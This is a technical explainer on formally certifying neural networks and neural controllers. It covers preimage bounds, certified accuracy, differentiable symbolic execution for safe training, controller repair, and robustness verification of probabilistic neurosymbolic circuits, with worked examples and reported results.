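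If a network computes ReLU(x) - 1 on [-5, 5] and an output of at least 0 is safe, the safe inputs are those from 1 to 5, or 40% of the range. Interval propagation over the whole range gives output bounds of [-1, 4], so it certifies nothing. The linear lower bound on the output is αx - 1 for any slope α between 0 and 1, which is at least 0 when x ≥ 1/α. With α = 0.5, this certifies the inputs from 2 to 5, or 30% of the range. With α = 1, it certifies the full 40% without splitting the range.

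How much volume the verifier can certify depends on the choice of slopes. Robustness verifiers set the slopes to improve the bound at the worst point in the box, because one bad point is enough for verification to fail. Zhang and colleagues instead set them to make the polytope as large as possible. When that is not enough, their tool splits a region, either along an input variable or at a neuron, and bounds each part again. The resulting polytopes do not overlap, so their volumes can be added. A user can stop the process at any time and still have a valid region.

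An upper bound on the output gives a region that contains the whole preimage. In the example, the linear upper bound on ReLU(x) is (x + 5)/2, so the output can be at least 0 only if x ≥ -3. The safe share is therefore at most 80%. Such an over-approximation can disprove a claimed share that is too high, but it cannot prove that the share is large, because it may include unsafe inputs.

Zhang and colleagues use preimages to check properties of the form

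vol(inputs in I that lead to O) / vol(I) ≥ p

where I is an input range, O is a set of acceptable outputs and p is the required share. Their example is a network that assigns a vehicle's position to one of four parking lots, each a unit square. The property is that the network chooses the first lot for at least 90% of the first square. With p = 1, this becomes the usual requirement that every input in I leads to an acceptable output.

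Computing the volume of a polytope exactly is #P-hard in general, which is why Yang and Chaudhuri use only boxes. Sampling random points gives a quick estimate of the volume but no guarantee. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* uses this estimate only as a trigger.

The procedure in this 2023 paper refines the polytopes until the estimated share reaches p, and only then computes the exact volume. If the exact share is at least p, the property holds; otherwise, the procedure continues refining. It is sound when it splits along input variables, and both sound and complete for ReLU networks when it splits at neurons, because fixing every neuron as active or inactive makes the linear bounds exact.

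All of this concerns a single network, which is enough for the small program because every run through the second branch ends safely and the safe inputs are just the preimage of y > 1. A controller in a loop requires tracing the unsafe states back through every step, which is called backward reachability. Zhang and colleagues cite several methods that overestimate the set of states from which a system can reach a target region. If the target is the unsafe region, every starting state outside that set is safe.

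### Sampling estimates the safe share without certifying it

The simplest way to estimate the safe share is to run the program on random inputs and count the safe runs. If the true share is p, the standard error of an estimate from N independent runs is

√(p(1 - p) / N)

because each run counts as 1 or 0, which has variance p(1 - p), and averaging N of them divides the variance by N. For the small program, 10,000 random inputs would give about 25%, with a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. The number of input variables does not appear in the formula, so sampling works as well for four variables as for one.

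The formula is no use when every run is safe, because it then gives an error of zero. A better bound uses the fact that if a share q of the inputs is unsafe, N random runs will all be safe with probability (1 - q)^N. This probability falls to 5% when q is about 3/N, so 10,000 safe runs give 95% confidence that less than 0.03% of the inputs are unsafe.

Random sampling often supports a much stronger safety figure than a verifier can prove. In one version of their cart-and-pole experiment, Yang and Chaudhuri required the pole to stay close to upright. All 100 random starts led to safe runs, which puts the unsafe share below 3% with 95% confidence, but the provably safe portion was only 0.78 for the program they had trained for safety. Loose bounds probably explain much of the difference, although a box also fails if just one small corner of it is unsafe.

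But the sampling figure applies only to random inputs. If a program's only violations lie between 2.5 and 2.5001, 10,000 random inputs from [-5, 5] would miss them about nine times out of ten, but an attacker could still find them, or a feedback loop could reach them by chance.

Both figures also treat every part of the range as equally important. A thermostat that usually starts at 61 degrees could have a certified volume of 90% and still fail on most days, if the other 10% lies around 61. Sampling can easily account for this by drawing inputs as often as they occur in use. A volume count would need to weight each box by how often its inputs occur.

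### Why image models are certified around test points

A grid is infeasible for images. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 input variables, and halving each pixel's range once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Even if someone could compute the certified share of the volume, it would mean little, because nearly every point in that space looks like random noise.

So researchers certify a small ball around each image in a test set. Yang and Chaudhuri point out that DIFFAI, the network training method that DIFFAI+ extends, never has to split its input range because it propagates only small regions around individual inputs, where the bounds are tighter. Using a test set also keeps the certified regions relevant, since its images are the kind the classifier is meant to handle.

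Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, use this measure for a system that recognises 12 kinds of German road signs by combining neural networks with logical rules. For each test image they compute L_i, a lower bound on the probability that the system gives to the correct label anywhere in the ball. Then

certified accuracy = (1/N) × (number of test images with L_i > 0.5)

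An image that the system gets wrong cannot count, because the unaltered image is itself in the ball.

The result depends on the radius of the ball. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius of an input as the largest perturbation that leaves the decision unchanged. In the small program, with the branch as the answer, this radius is the distance to 2.5. Suppose the test inputs are -4, 0, 2, 3 and 4, and the program takes the correct branch on all of them. Their distances are 6.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. With exact proofs, certified accuracy is 60% at a radius of 1 and 40% at a radius of 2. For a real network the maximal safe radius is usually unknown, so certified accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that are correctly labelled and for which the verifier can prove that the decision stays the same within the chosen radius.

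A test set is a sample, so the standard error from the previous section applies here too. Yang and colleagues certified 75.5% of 3,888 test images at a radius of 0.50, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. The standard error is

√(0.755 × 0.245 / 3,888) = 0.0069

or about 0.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 74.1% to 76.9%. With only 100 test images, the standard error would be 4.3 points, and a difference of a few points between two separately tested systems could easily be chance.

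The interval describes the share of similar images that the same method would certify. True robust accuracy may be higher, since some images without a certificate are robust anyway. The interval does not apply to images from a different camera or country, because its formula assumes that the test images are an independent sample of the images it describes. The certificates of Yang and colleagues can also be wrong. They rely on randomised smoothing, which estimates the networks' outputs using random noise, and each holds with 99.9% confidence. On average, at most about 4 of the 3,888 images (0.1%) would receive a false certificate.

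## Can training raise the certified fraction?

Finer boxes and tighter bounds can only certify inputs that are already safe. In the small program with the network 0.4x, that limits the certified volume to 25%. If the network computed 0.4x + 3.1 instead, its output would always be above 1, so every run would take the safe branch and the certified volume would be 100%.

Yang and Chaudhuri designed Differentiable Symbolic Execution (DSE) to find changes like this during training. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that reduces a loss. Using it here requires a loss that measures the safety of the whole program and responds to small changes in the network.

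### Safety as a constraint on training

Two losses are involved, and both depend on the network's weights θ. The data loss Q(θ) measures how far the network's outputs are from those in a set of examples. The safety loss C(θ) measures the worst run from any allowed start, by adding up the distance from each state on that run to the nearest safe state. The training problem is

minimise Q(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ 0

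Since C is never negative, the constraint requires every run to be safe. Yang and Chaudhuri turn this into a problem without a constraint by using a Lagrange multiplier λ:

max over λ ≥ 0 of (min over θ of Q(θ) + λC(θ))

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes safety violations. For a fixed λ, training minimizes the total loss over the network's weights. If the program is still unsafe, a higher λ penalizes violations more in the next round. In theory the rounds produce a mixture of several networks, and Yang and Chaudhuri keep the one with the largest weight in the mixture. For the actual training runs, they give the loss as the sum of the data loss and the safety loss, which is the case λ = 1.

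Training is difficult because C can jump. In the small program, the worst run with the network 0.4x starts at x = 2.5 and ends with z = 12.5, so C is 11.5. Adding a constant to the network's output sends fewer inputs into the first branch and gradually lowers C to 4, but when the last input leaves that branch, C drops to 0. In a program whose branches assign constants to z, C would stay the same until that drop, so its gradient would be zero and gradient descent could not lower it. DSE therefore replaces C with an approximation, C#.

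### From paths to a gradient

DSE starts with one box that covers the whole starting range and carries bounds along one path at a time. At each branch, it picks a side at random, with probability equal to the share of the box that satisfies that side's guard. In the small program, the y ≤ 1 path has a probability of 0.75 and the other path 0.25.

Each box along a path then gets a loss. If the box overlaps the safe set, the loss is the share of the box that lies outside it. If they don't overlap, the loss is 1 plus the distance between them. On the y ≤ 1 path, z is in [5, 15], which is 4 away from the nearest safe value, so the loss is 5. The other path is safe and has a loss of 0. The approximate safety loss is the average over paths:

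C# = 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75

C# is an average, so it is a poor guide to the size of the worst violation, which was 11.5 here. But C# is zero only if every path with a positive probability is safe.

Write p for a path's probability and U for its loss. Both depend on the weights, so by the product rule the gradient of the sum of pU has two terms:

∇C# = (sum of p∇U) + (sum of U∇p)

The first term makes a path safer by changing what happens along it, and the second makes unsafe paths less likely. In the small program, the first term is zero because z is x + 10 on the unsafe path whatever the network does. The second is 5∇p, so gradient descent lowers p by pushing y up and out of the unsafe branch.

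The first term matters when the calculation also uses the network's output. Suppose the first branch computed z := y + 5. The box for z would be [3, 6], with a loss of 3, and lowering the smallest possible y by 0.5 would cut the loss to 2.5. The second term would still push y upwards, towards the safe branch, so the two terms can push y in opposite directions.

A program with a loop has too many paths to sum over, so DSE estimates the gradient from sampled ones. This works directly for the first term, in which each path is weighted by its probability. For the second, Yang and Chaudhuri use the identity ∇p = p∇log p, which puts the same weight back in:

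∇C# = E[∇U] + E[U∇log p]

Here E is the average over randomly sampled paths. The second term is the REINFORCE estimator, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. The first term is added because the weights affect a path's loss as well as its probability.

### Why a join leaves nothing to learn from

Before DSE, the leading method for training with worst-case bounds was DIFFAI, which propagates boxes through a single network and trains on the resulting loss. It could not handle general if statements, so Yang and Chaudhuri extended it to DIFFAI+, which joins the paths after every branch. In the small program, the joined box for z is [-10, 15], and 14 of its 25 units lie above 1, which gives a loss of 0.56.

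This loss stays the same for small changes to the network, as adding a constant to 0.4x shows:

| Constant added | Bounds on y | Probability of the unsafe path | Loss with separate paths | Loss after a join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | [-4, 0] | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | [-2, 2] | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.56 |
| 1 | [-1, 3] | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| 2 | [0, 4] | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 4 | [2, 6] | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as both branches are possible, the joined box is [-10, 15] regardless of y, so the gradient is zero. Yang and Chaudhuri split the starting range into 100 boxes for DIFFAI+ and average the losses, but the loss then has 100 small steps instead of one large one and is still flat between them.

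The first row shows that DSE has a flat region too. Once the whole box takes the unsafe branch, the probability of that path is 1, and small changes to the network leave it at 1.

### Five small programs

Yang and Chaudhuri wrote five short programs, which they call patterns, to show where the two methods differ. They trained networks of about 33,000, 500,000 and 2 million parameters on the safety loss alone. The numbers below are provably safe portions, in order of network size.

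| Pattern | Role of the network | DIFFAI+ | DSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides the branch; branches assign constants | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| 2 | Decides the branch; the result also depends on x | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.70, 0.78, 0.73 |
| 3 | Also enters the result; the other branch is safe | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| 4 | Also enters the result; one branch has a dead end | 0.0, 0.0, 0.58 | 0.76, 0.80, 0.97 |
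| 5 | Also enters the result; the other branch is unsafe | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |

Patterns 1 and 2 confirm the zero-gradient argument. Pattern 3 is the control, where the network can make the program safe by improving a single branch, and both methods do this.

Pattern 4 sets z to 1 if y ≤ -1 and to 2 + y² otherwise, and requires z ≤ 1. The second branch always violates this requirement, but by the least at y = 0. The first gradient term pulls y towards 0, where some runs of DSE got stuck. Yang and Chaudhuri attribute the 0.58 for DIFFAI+ to lucky starting weights in the largest network.

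In Patterns 1 and 2, the untrained networks sent every input into the unsafe branch, where the table above shows no slope. DSE still learned, presumably because the interval bounds on y were loose enough to include values that take the other branch. If so, loose bounds helped training here, even though they make verification harder.

### Thermostats, aircraft and racing cars

For larger tests, Yang and Chaudhuri wrote control programs without networks, then replaced parts of them with networks and trained these to imitate the originals. The thermostat must keep a room between 55 and 83 degrees for 20 steps. The aircraft must stay more than 40 units of distance from another plane for 15 steps. In Racetrack, two vehicles start from the same place and must hit neither the walls nor each other for 20 steps. These are the results for the smallest and largest training sets:

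| Task | Training examples | Safe portion: DIFFAI+ | Safe portion: DSE | Test data loss: DIFFAI+ | Test data loss: DSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 200 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Thermostat | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Aircraft | 150 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Aircraft | 7,500 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Racetrack | 200 | 0.0 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Racetrack | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

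Racetrack is the most convincing case. The planner that generated its training data avoided walls but ignored the other vehicle, so no amount of that data could teach the networks to keep the vehicles apart. With DSE, the networks had to learn this from the safety loss, and they reached 0.99 with 1,000 examples.

The thermostat task is the least convincing case. At 10,000 examples, the paper's main text reports a certified fraction of 0.95 for both DIFFAI+ and training on data alone, although the appendix table lists 0.80 for DIFFAI+. With enough good data, training on data alone nearly solved this task. But when 45% of the 10,000 examples were unsafe, it reached only 0.59, while DSE still reached 0.99. In the aircraft task, with 7,500 examples and 49% unsafe data, training on data alone reached 0.00 and DSE reached 1.00.

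The safety gains came with little loss of accuracy on these tasks. DSE fitted the training data less closely than DIFFAI+, but its loss on new data was about the same, and slightly lower for the aircraft. It also trained faster than DIFFAI+, taking under an hour versus over 90 minutes for the thermostat, under 90 minutes versus over 2 hours for the aircraft, and about 13 hours versus over 17 hours for Racetrack.

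### A zero training loss is not a certificate

DSE trains on samples of 50 paths, and a sample of that size has about a 60% chance of missing a path that occurs with 1% probability. Some runs of Pattern 2 ended with a safety loss of zero while an unsafe path remained, which is why its safe portion stopped between 0.70 and 0.78. Only the sound analysis after training revealed the unsafe path. In that analysis, the thermostat's safe portion never exceeded 0.99, so part of the program remained unproved.

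Training also failed in the flat regions. With 40 steps instead of 20 and only 200 examples, the thermostat's safe portion under DSE was 0.36, because in some runs the boxes became so narrow that each fitted into one unsafe path. With 10,000 examples it was 0.99 again. When Yang and Chaudhuri narrowed the starting range to between 60.0 and 60.1 degrees, DSE, DIFFAI+ and training on data alone all scored 0.33 with 200 examples and 1 with 10,000, so the safety loss did not increase the safe portion. Narrower boxes make a proof easier but remove the gradient between branches. Yang and Chaudhuri left open how to balance easier proofs against the lost gradient.

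The experiments are small by the standards of 2026. The three control tasks in the table use networks with about 4,500 to 8,900 parameters and vary a single input. The networks with 2 million parameters appear only in programs a few lines long.

The comparison also depends on a baseline that Yang and Chaudhuri built themselves. DSE differs from it by keeping paths separate and by including each path's probability in the gradient. No experiment tests a method that keeps paths separate but leaves out the probabilities. Such a method would fail on Pattern 1, where only the probability depends on the network, but it might do well on the control tasks, where the networks also determine what happens along each path.

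On the cart-and-pole task, DSE reached a certified fraction of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for training on data alone and 0.62 for DIFFAI+, but all three programs were safe in all 100 sampled runs. DSE may therefore mostly have produced a program that interval bounds can follow more closely, with little change in how often it is actually unsafe. This is still a real gain in the certified fraction, and much of the research on certified training aims for it.

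### Tighter losses for single networks

For an image classifier, the ideal training loss would be the worst loss anywhere in the ball around each image. Nobody can compute this exactly for large networks, but it lies between two quantities that people can compute:

L_adv ≤ worst loss in the ball ≤ L_ver

The adversarial loss L_adv is the loss at the worst point an attack finds. Training on it gives networks that resist attacks but are hard to certify. The verified loss L_ver comes from sound bounds on the network's outputs. Networks trained on L_ver are easy to certify but make more mistakes on unaltered images.

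The original interval method starts with the ordinary loss and gradually shifts the weight to L_ver as ε grows. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes several refinements. CROWN-IBP uses linear bounds for the network's final output and intervals for the layers before it. SABR runs an attack, then propagates only a small box around the point it finds. MTL-IBP minimizes the weighted sum αL_ver + (1 - α)L_adv.

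The losses in SABR and MTL-IBP can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that a network is robust. Researchers therefore run a complete verifier on the trained network. DSE similarly uses an approximate loss for training and a sound analysis after training.

These methods are still based on plain intervals, even though intervals give loose bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that all recent leading methods use intervals.

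The gains from the refinements are less clear, because every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report only one choice of settings. Kaulen and colleagues used automated tuning with a fixed budget to search for each method's full range of best trade-offs. They found that earlier papers had tuned most methods poorly. After proper tuning, recent progress was much smaller than those papers had claimed, especially for larger perturbations. SABR tended to do best when ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did. Yang and Chaudhuri also report one configuration of each method for each data size, so tuning could explain part of the gap between DSE and DIFFAI+, although it cannot fix a zero gradient.

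### Controllers that learn by trial and error

DSE needs the code of the whole program, including the equations for how the aircraft moves or the room heats up. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from rewards in an environment whose equations are unknown. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces CAROL, which deals with this by training a second network to predict the environment. CAROL propagates intervals through the controller and this learned model together. It certifies a lower bound on the total reward when an attacker can falsify the controller's observations.

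CAROL's worked example has a state s that starts at 1 and a controller that outputs whatever it observes. At each step, the reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is that same sum plus random noise that averages to zero. Without an attack, the total reward over two steps is 2 + 4 = 6. If each observation can be off by 0.5, the first action is between 0.5 and 1.5, the next state is between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second action is between 1 and 3. The total reward is then between 4 and 8, so the certified lower bound is 4. CAROL trains on the gap between the reward without an attack and this bound, again with a Lagrange multiplier.

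On four simulated robots, CAROL obtained better certified rewards than three methods that did not train for them. But these certificates are weaker than those of DSE in several ways:

- They hold only with high probability, because the learned model may be wrong. In the experiments the model's error stays within its stated limit with a probability of 0.9 at each step. Over ten steps this probability falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the theoretical guarantee loosens accordingly.
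- They cover perturbations of 1/255, although training used perturbations 13 to 19 times larger.
- They cover short periods. CAROL could not certify a good reward for the four-legged Ant over 10 steps, or for HalfCheetah over 20.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, train directly for tight bounds. They add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

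L = L_pred + λ log(1 + V)

where L_pred is the prediction error and V is the total width of the boxes that contain the system's possible states, added up over all variables and time steps. Training begins with predictions one step ahead and gradually extends them. On a quadrotor and a robot that pushes objects, this gave much tighter bounds at a slight cost in accuracy. The bounds are easier to use in a proof, but the penalty does not depend on where the unsafe states are, so a system can score well on it and still be heading for a wall. The guarantees again apply to the learned model of the robot. And since the equations in these experiments are differentiable throughout, they do not test the problem of branches that DSE was designed for.

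Controllers that use camera images have much larger inputs. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) fine-tunes a controller that is already safe in tests for provable safety, using a set of starting states that changes during training.

Other methods train on counterexamples, so they don't need a gradient through the verifier. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an approach in which a network learns from sampled states, a solver searches for a state where the proof fails, and training resumes with that state included.

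### Safe by construction, or repaired afterwards

Another option is to work out which controllers are safe before training starts. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, divide the states into cells and the possible controllers into groups. For each cell, they compute which groups can lead to an obstacle and exclude them. During training, a projection step moves the network's weights back into an allowed group whenever they leave it.

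Sun and Shoukry's method makes the trained controller safe regardless of its training data, and the region of safe starting states is known in advance. If every group could lead from a given cell to an obstacle, the guarantee excludes that cell, and training cannot change that. The method needs a mathematical model of the system. It does not guarantee that the controller reaches its goal, so they check that separately.

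Repair starts with a trained controller that has failed verification. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a tool for controllers that choose one fixed action for each cell of a grid. When the verifier finds a box of states that may become unsafe, ReachECO looks for another action that keeps those states safe. If there is none, the mistake happened earlier, so the tool goes back a step and searches again. A solver then chooses one action for each affected cell so that all the repairs are satisfied together, and the other cells keep their original actions.

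In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers in about 19 seconds each, given only which states count as collisions. It changed about 13% of the cells, and the resulting proofs hold for unlimited time. Kresse and colleagues also tried training for 200,000 more steps with a safety objective, but none of those controllers was safe in every sampled run. The tasks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main open problem.

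The same experiments included a simulated car, and the results leave open the same question as those for the cart and pole. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier could not certify it. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The sampled runs almost never entered several of the changed regions. Those regions may contain rare failures that sampling missed, or they may contain states that the car cannot actually reach but that the verifier's loose bounds include.

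## How is a program certified when its symbolic part computes probabilities?

A small change in a network's output can send branching code down a different path. Rules that work directly on probabilities do not have this problem. The driving system of Manginas and colleagues outputs the probability that its two rules hold: brake for a red light or a car in front, and do exactly one of braking and accelerating. This probability is a sum of products of the networks' outputs, so it changes smoothly with them, and the verifier does not have to split cases at branch conditions or follow separate paths. However, the sum can have an enormous number of terms, which makes verification difficult.

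### Adding up the worlds in which the rules hold

A world is one assignment of true or false to every variable in the rules. The weighted model count (WMC) of a formula φ is the total probability of the worlds in which φ is true:

WMC(φ) = sum, over every world ω in which φ is true, of (product of p(v) for each variable v that is true in ω) × (product of 1 - p(v) for each variable v that is false in ω)

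The networks supply the probabilities p(v). In Manginas and colleagues' example, these probabilities are 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating.

| Action | Red light | Car in front | Probability | Do the rules hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | either | either | 0.7 | yes |
| Accelerate | no | no | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024 | yes |
| Accelerate | yes | either | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | no |
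| Accelerate | no | yes | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.096 | no |

The rules hold with probability 0.7 + 0.024 = 0.724. For any other probabilities, the same calculation is

p = (1 - car)(1 - red) · accelerate + brake

This formula treats braking and accelerating as a single choice. That suits the action network, whose final step is a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities adding up to 1. The general definition of WMC would treat them as two independent events if someone applied it literally to all four variables. The vehicle would then do both or neither with probability 0.42, which breaks the second rule, and the total would be

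0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.497

An image counts as robust only if p stays above 0.5, so this image passes under the first reading but not the second. Anyone reusing the method has to check how the circuit handles mutually exclusive outputs.

### Turning rules into a circuit

A formula with n variables has 2^n worlds, so listing them is practical only for small formulas. Computing a weighted model count (WMC) exactly is #P-complete, and *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) reports that even approximating it with probabilistic guarantees is NP-hard. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) notes that a system that learns through its rules also needs the count thousands of times during training.

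Knowledge compilation performs most of the computation once, in advance, by rewriting the formula as a circuit of ANDs, ORs and negations in a form that lets arithmetic replace the logic. Each AND becomes a multiplication, each OR an addition, and each negation 1 - x. The resulting arithmetic circuit can then compute the WMC for new probabilities in a single pass.

The replacement gives the correct probability only if the two sides of an OR cannot both be true and the two sides of an AND share no variable. For "red light or car in front", adding the two probabilities gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which counts the worlds with both twice. Compilation rewrites the condition as two cases that cannot both be true, "red light" and "no red light, but a car in front", which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92.

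Manginas and colleagues then certify an image as follows:

1. Compile the rules into an arithmetic circuit.
2. Connect the networks' outputs to the circuit's inputs, and save everything as one graph in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks.
3. Give the graph to an ordinary neural network verifier, together with the image and ε.
4. Certify the image if the verifier's lower bound on p is above 0.5.

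The verifier needs no new rules for the symbolic part because the circuit contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications. The experiments use auto_LiRPA as the verifier, set to plain interval propagation.

### Bounding the driving rules

Suppose the networks' outputs, over every image in the perturbation set, stay within these ranges:

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
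| red | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| car | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| accelerate | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| brake | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (1 - car)(1 - red) | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| (1 - car)(1 - red) · accelerate | 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 | 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 |
| p | 0.006 + 0.6 = 0.606 | 0.06 + 0.8 = 0.86 |

The lower bound of 0.606 is above 0.5, so the image gets a certificate.

These are the tightest possible bounds for the four ranges, because each variable occurs only once in the formula. They are still wider than the truth. The lower bound combines accelerate = 0.2 with brake = 0.6, but the two must add up to 1. Replacing accelerate with 1 - brake gives

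p = q + brake · (1 - q), where q = (1 - car)(1 - red)

Now p increases with both brake and q, so it lies between 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.612 and 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.83.

The correction is small here, but it can decide whether an image is certified. For a vehicle on an open road, with accelerate in [0.7, 1], brake in [0, 0.3], and both red and car in [0, 0.2], the original formula gives a lower bound of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 = 0.448, so certification fails. With accelerate = 1 - brake, the lowest possible value of p is 0.64, at brake = 0, so certification succeeds. An exact solver given only the four ranges would also fail to certify the image, because the ranges allow accelerate = 0.7 together with brake = 0. It would succeed only if it were also given the missing constraint or a rewritten formula.

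### Why exact bounds take so long to compute

Interval propagation can also lose precision inside the circuit when a variable occurs more than once. The probability that exactly one of two independent events happens is a(1 - b) + (1 - a)b. If a and b are both in [0.4, 0.6], each term lies in [0.16, 0.36], so interval propagation bounds the sum by [0.32, 0.72], although its true range is [0.48, 0.52].

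The true range can be found by checking only the corners of the box, where every variable is at its lower or upper bound. These circuits never multiply a variable by itself, so the result is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, and is therefore highest at one of that variable's bounds. From any point in the box, one can move each variable in turn to one of its bounds without lowering the result, and finish at a corner. The same argument works for the minimum.

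Each of the n variables has two ends, so there are 2^n corners. The driving rules have 16, but it isn't necessary to try them all, because raising red or car always lowers p and raising brake or accelerate always raises it. In the formula for "exactly one", however, raising a increases the result when b is below 0.5 and decreases it when b is above 0.5, so which end to use for a depends on the choice for b. In a large circuit with many such dependencies, an exact method may have to search a large part of the 2^n corners.

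The first version of the paper, from February 2025, describes computing exact bounds as NP^#P-hard. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and the superscript means that the checker may also use a counting procedure. Manginas and colleagues justify the claim by noting that one can search through the corners and compute a WMC at each. This shows that search plus counting is enough to solve the problem, but it does not rule out a faster method.

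The published version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), states more precisely that "a decision version of the core computation" is NP^PP-complete. A decision version has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether p can reach a given threshold. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it, so the new claim also limits how hard the problem can be. PP is the class of majority questions. Its standard example, given in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), is MAJSAT, the question of whether most inputs make a circuit true.

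*NP^#P = ∃PP and other remarks about maximized counting* (Monniaux, 2022) proves that NP^PP and NP^#P are equal, so replacing #P with PP does not change the class. It also describes a complete problem with the same structure as the certification problem: given a formula F(x, y) and a number B, is there an x for which at least B values of y make F true? Choosing x corresponds to choosing a corner, and counting the values of y corresponds to computing the WMC there.

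Both claims concern rules that have not yet been compiled into a circuit. Once the circuit exists, checking a corner takes one pass, and the remaining problem for each image is in NP. General solvers for search problems that involve counting are also improving. *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting Exactly with Probabilistic Circuits* (Li, Jiang and Xue, 2025) speeds up exact solving by tracking lower and upper bounds during the search. Interval propagation avoids the search but gives looser bounds.

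### What the looser bounds cost when adding digits

Manginas and colleagues measured how much computation this takes on a task in which the circuit can grow while the network stays the same. The task is to add the digits shown in several images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network that reads single digits with 98% accuracy supplies the probabilities, and the circuit combines them into a probability for each possible sum. Five digits give 50 network outputs, so the box has 2^50 (about 10^15) corners.

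They compared two methods. One uses intervals for the whole graph. The other uses intervals for the network and then gives the circuit's polynomial to the Gurobi optimiser, which finds its exact extremes over the box of network outputs. Robustness here means that a correct answer stays the same, so the percentages are certified accuracies. These are the results at ε = 0.001, next to the ordinary accuracy that one would expect if the network's errors were independent:

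| Digits | Expected accuracy without perturbation (0.98^n) | Certified: exact bounds for the circuit | Certified: intervals throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 78.31% | 76.67% |

The interval method's certified accuracy falls by 13.9 points as the number of digits increases from two to five. The expected accuracy falls by 5.6 points, so ordinary misreadings explain about two fifths of the drop. This estimate is rough because two misreadings can cancel out and leave the sum correct.

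Most of the rest also seems to come from the images rather than the circuit. The two-digit result of 90.60% matches what we would expect if each image independently had a 95.2% chance of being readable and certifiable. At that rate, certified accuracy would be 86.2% for three digits, 82.1% for four and 78.1% for five, which is close to the results in both columns. Each extra image therefore lowers certified accuracy by about 5%, of which about 2% is due to misreading. The circuit's size has a clear effect only on the interval method's five-digit result, which is 1.4 points below this prediction.

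The average bounds show the same pattern. For two digits, the probability of the correct sum lies between 0.871 and 0.981 with exact bounds for the circuit, and between 0.871 and 0.982 with intervals. For five digits, it lies between 0.731 and 0.928 with exact bounds, and between 0.716 and 0.958 with intervals.

Intervals may do so well here because the network's probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1. If a and b are both in [0.98, 1], intervals put the probability of "exactly one" in [0, 0.04], while the true range is [0, 0.039]. In the earlier example, with both in [0.4, 0.6], intervals gave a range ten times as wide as the true one. The small gap between the two methods might therefore not carry over to networks that often give intermediate probabilities, or to larger perturbations. Manginas and colleagues report certified accuracy only at ε = 0.001.

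### Running times

The full experiment covered two to six digits and three values of ε, which makes 15 combinations, each with a limit of 72 hours. The interval method finished all of them on a single processor thread. Gurobi could use up to 1,024 threads, but the exact method failed in three cases:

- At ε = 0.01, it did not finish a single example with five digits, or with six.
- At ε = 0.001 with six digits, it finished fewer than 5% of the examples.

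Each test image appears only once, so there are about 1,666 six-digit examples. The solver finished fewer than 84 of them in 72 hours, an average of more than 50 minutes per example if it worked through them one at a time.

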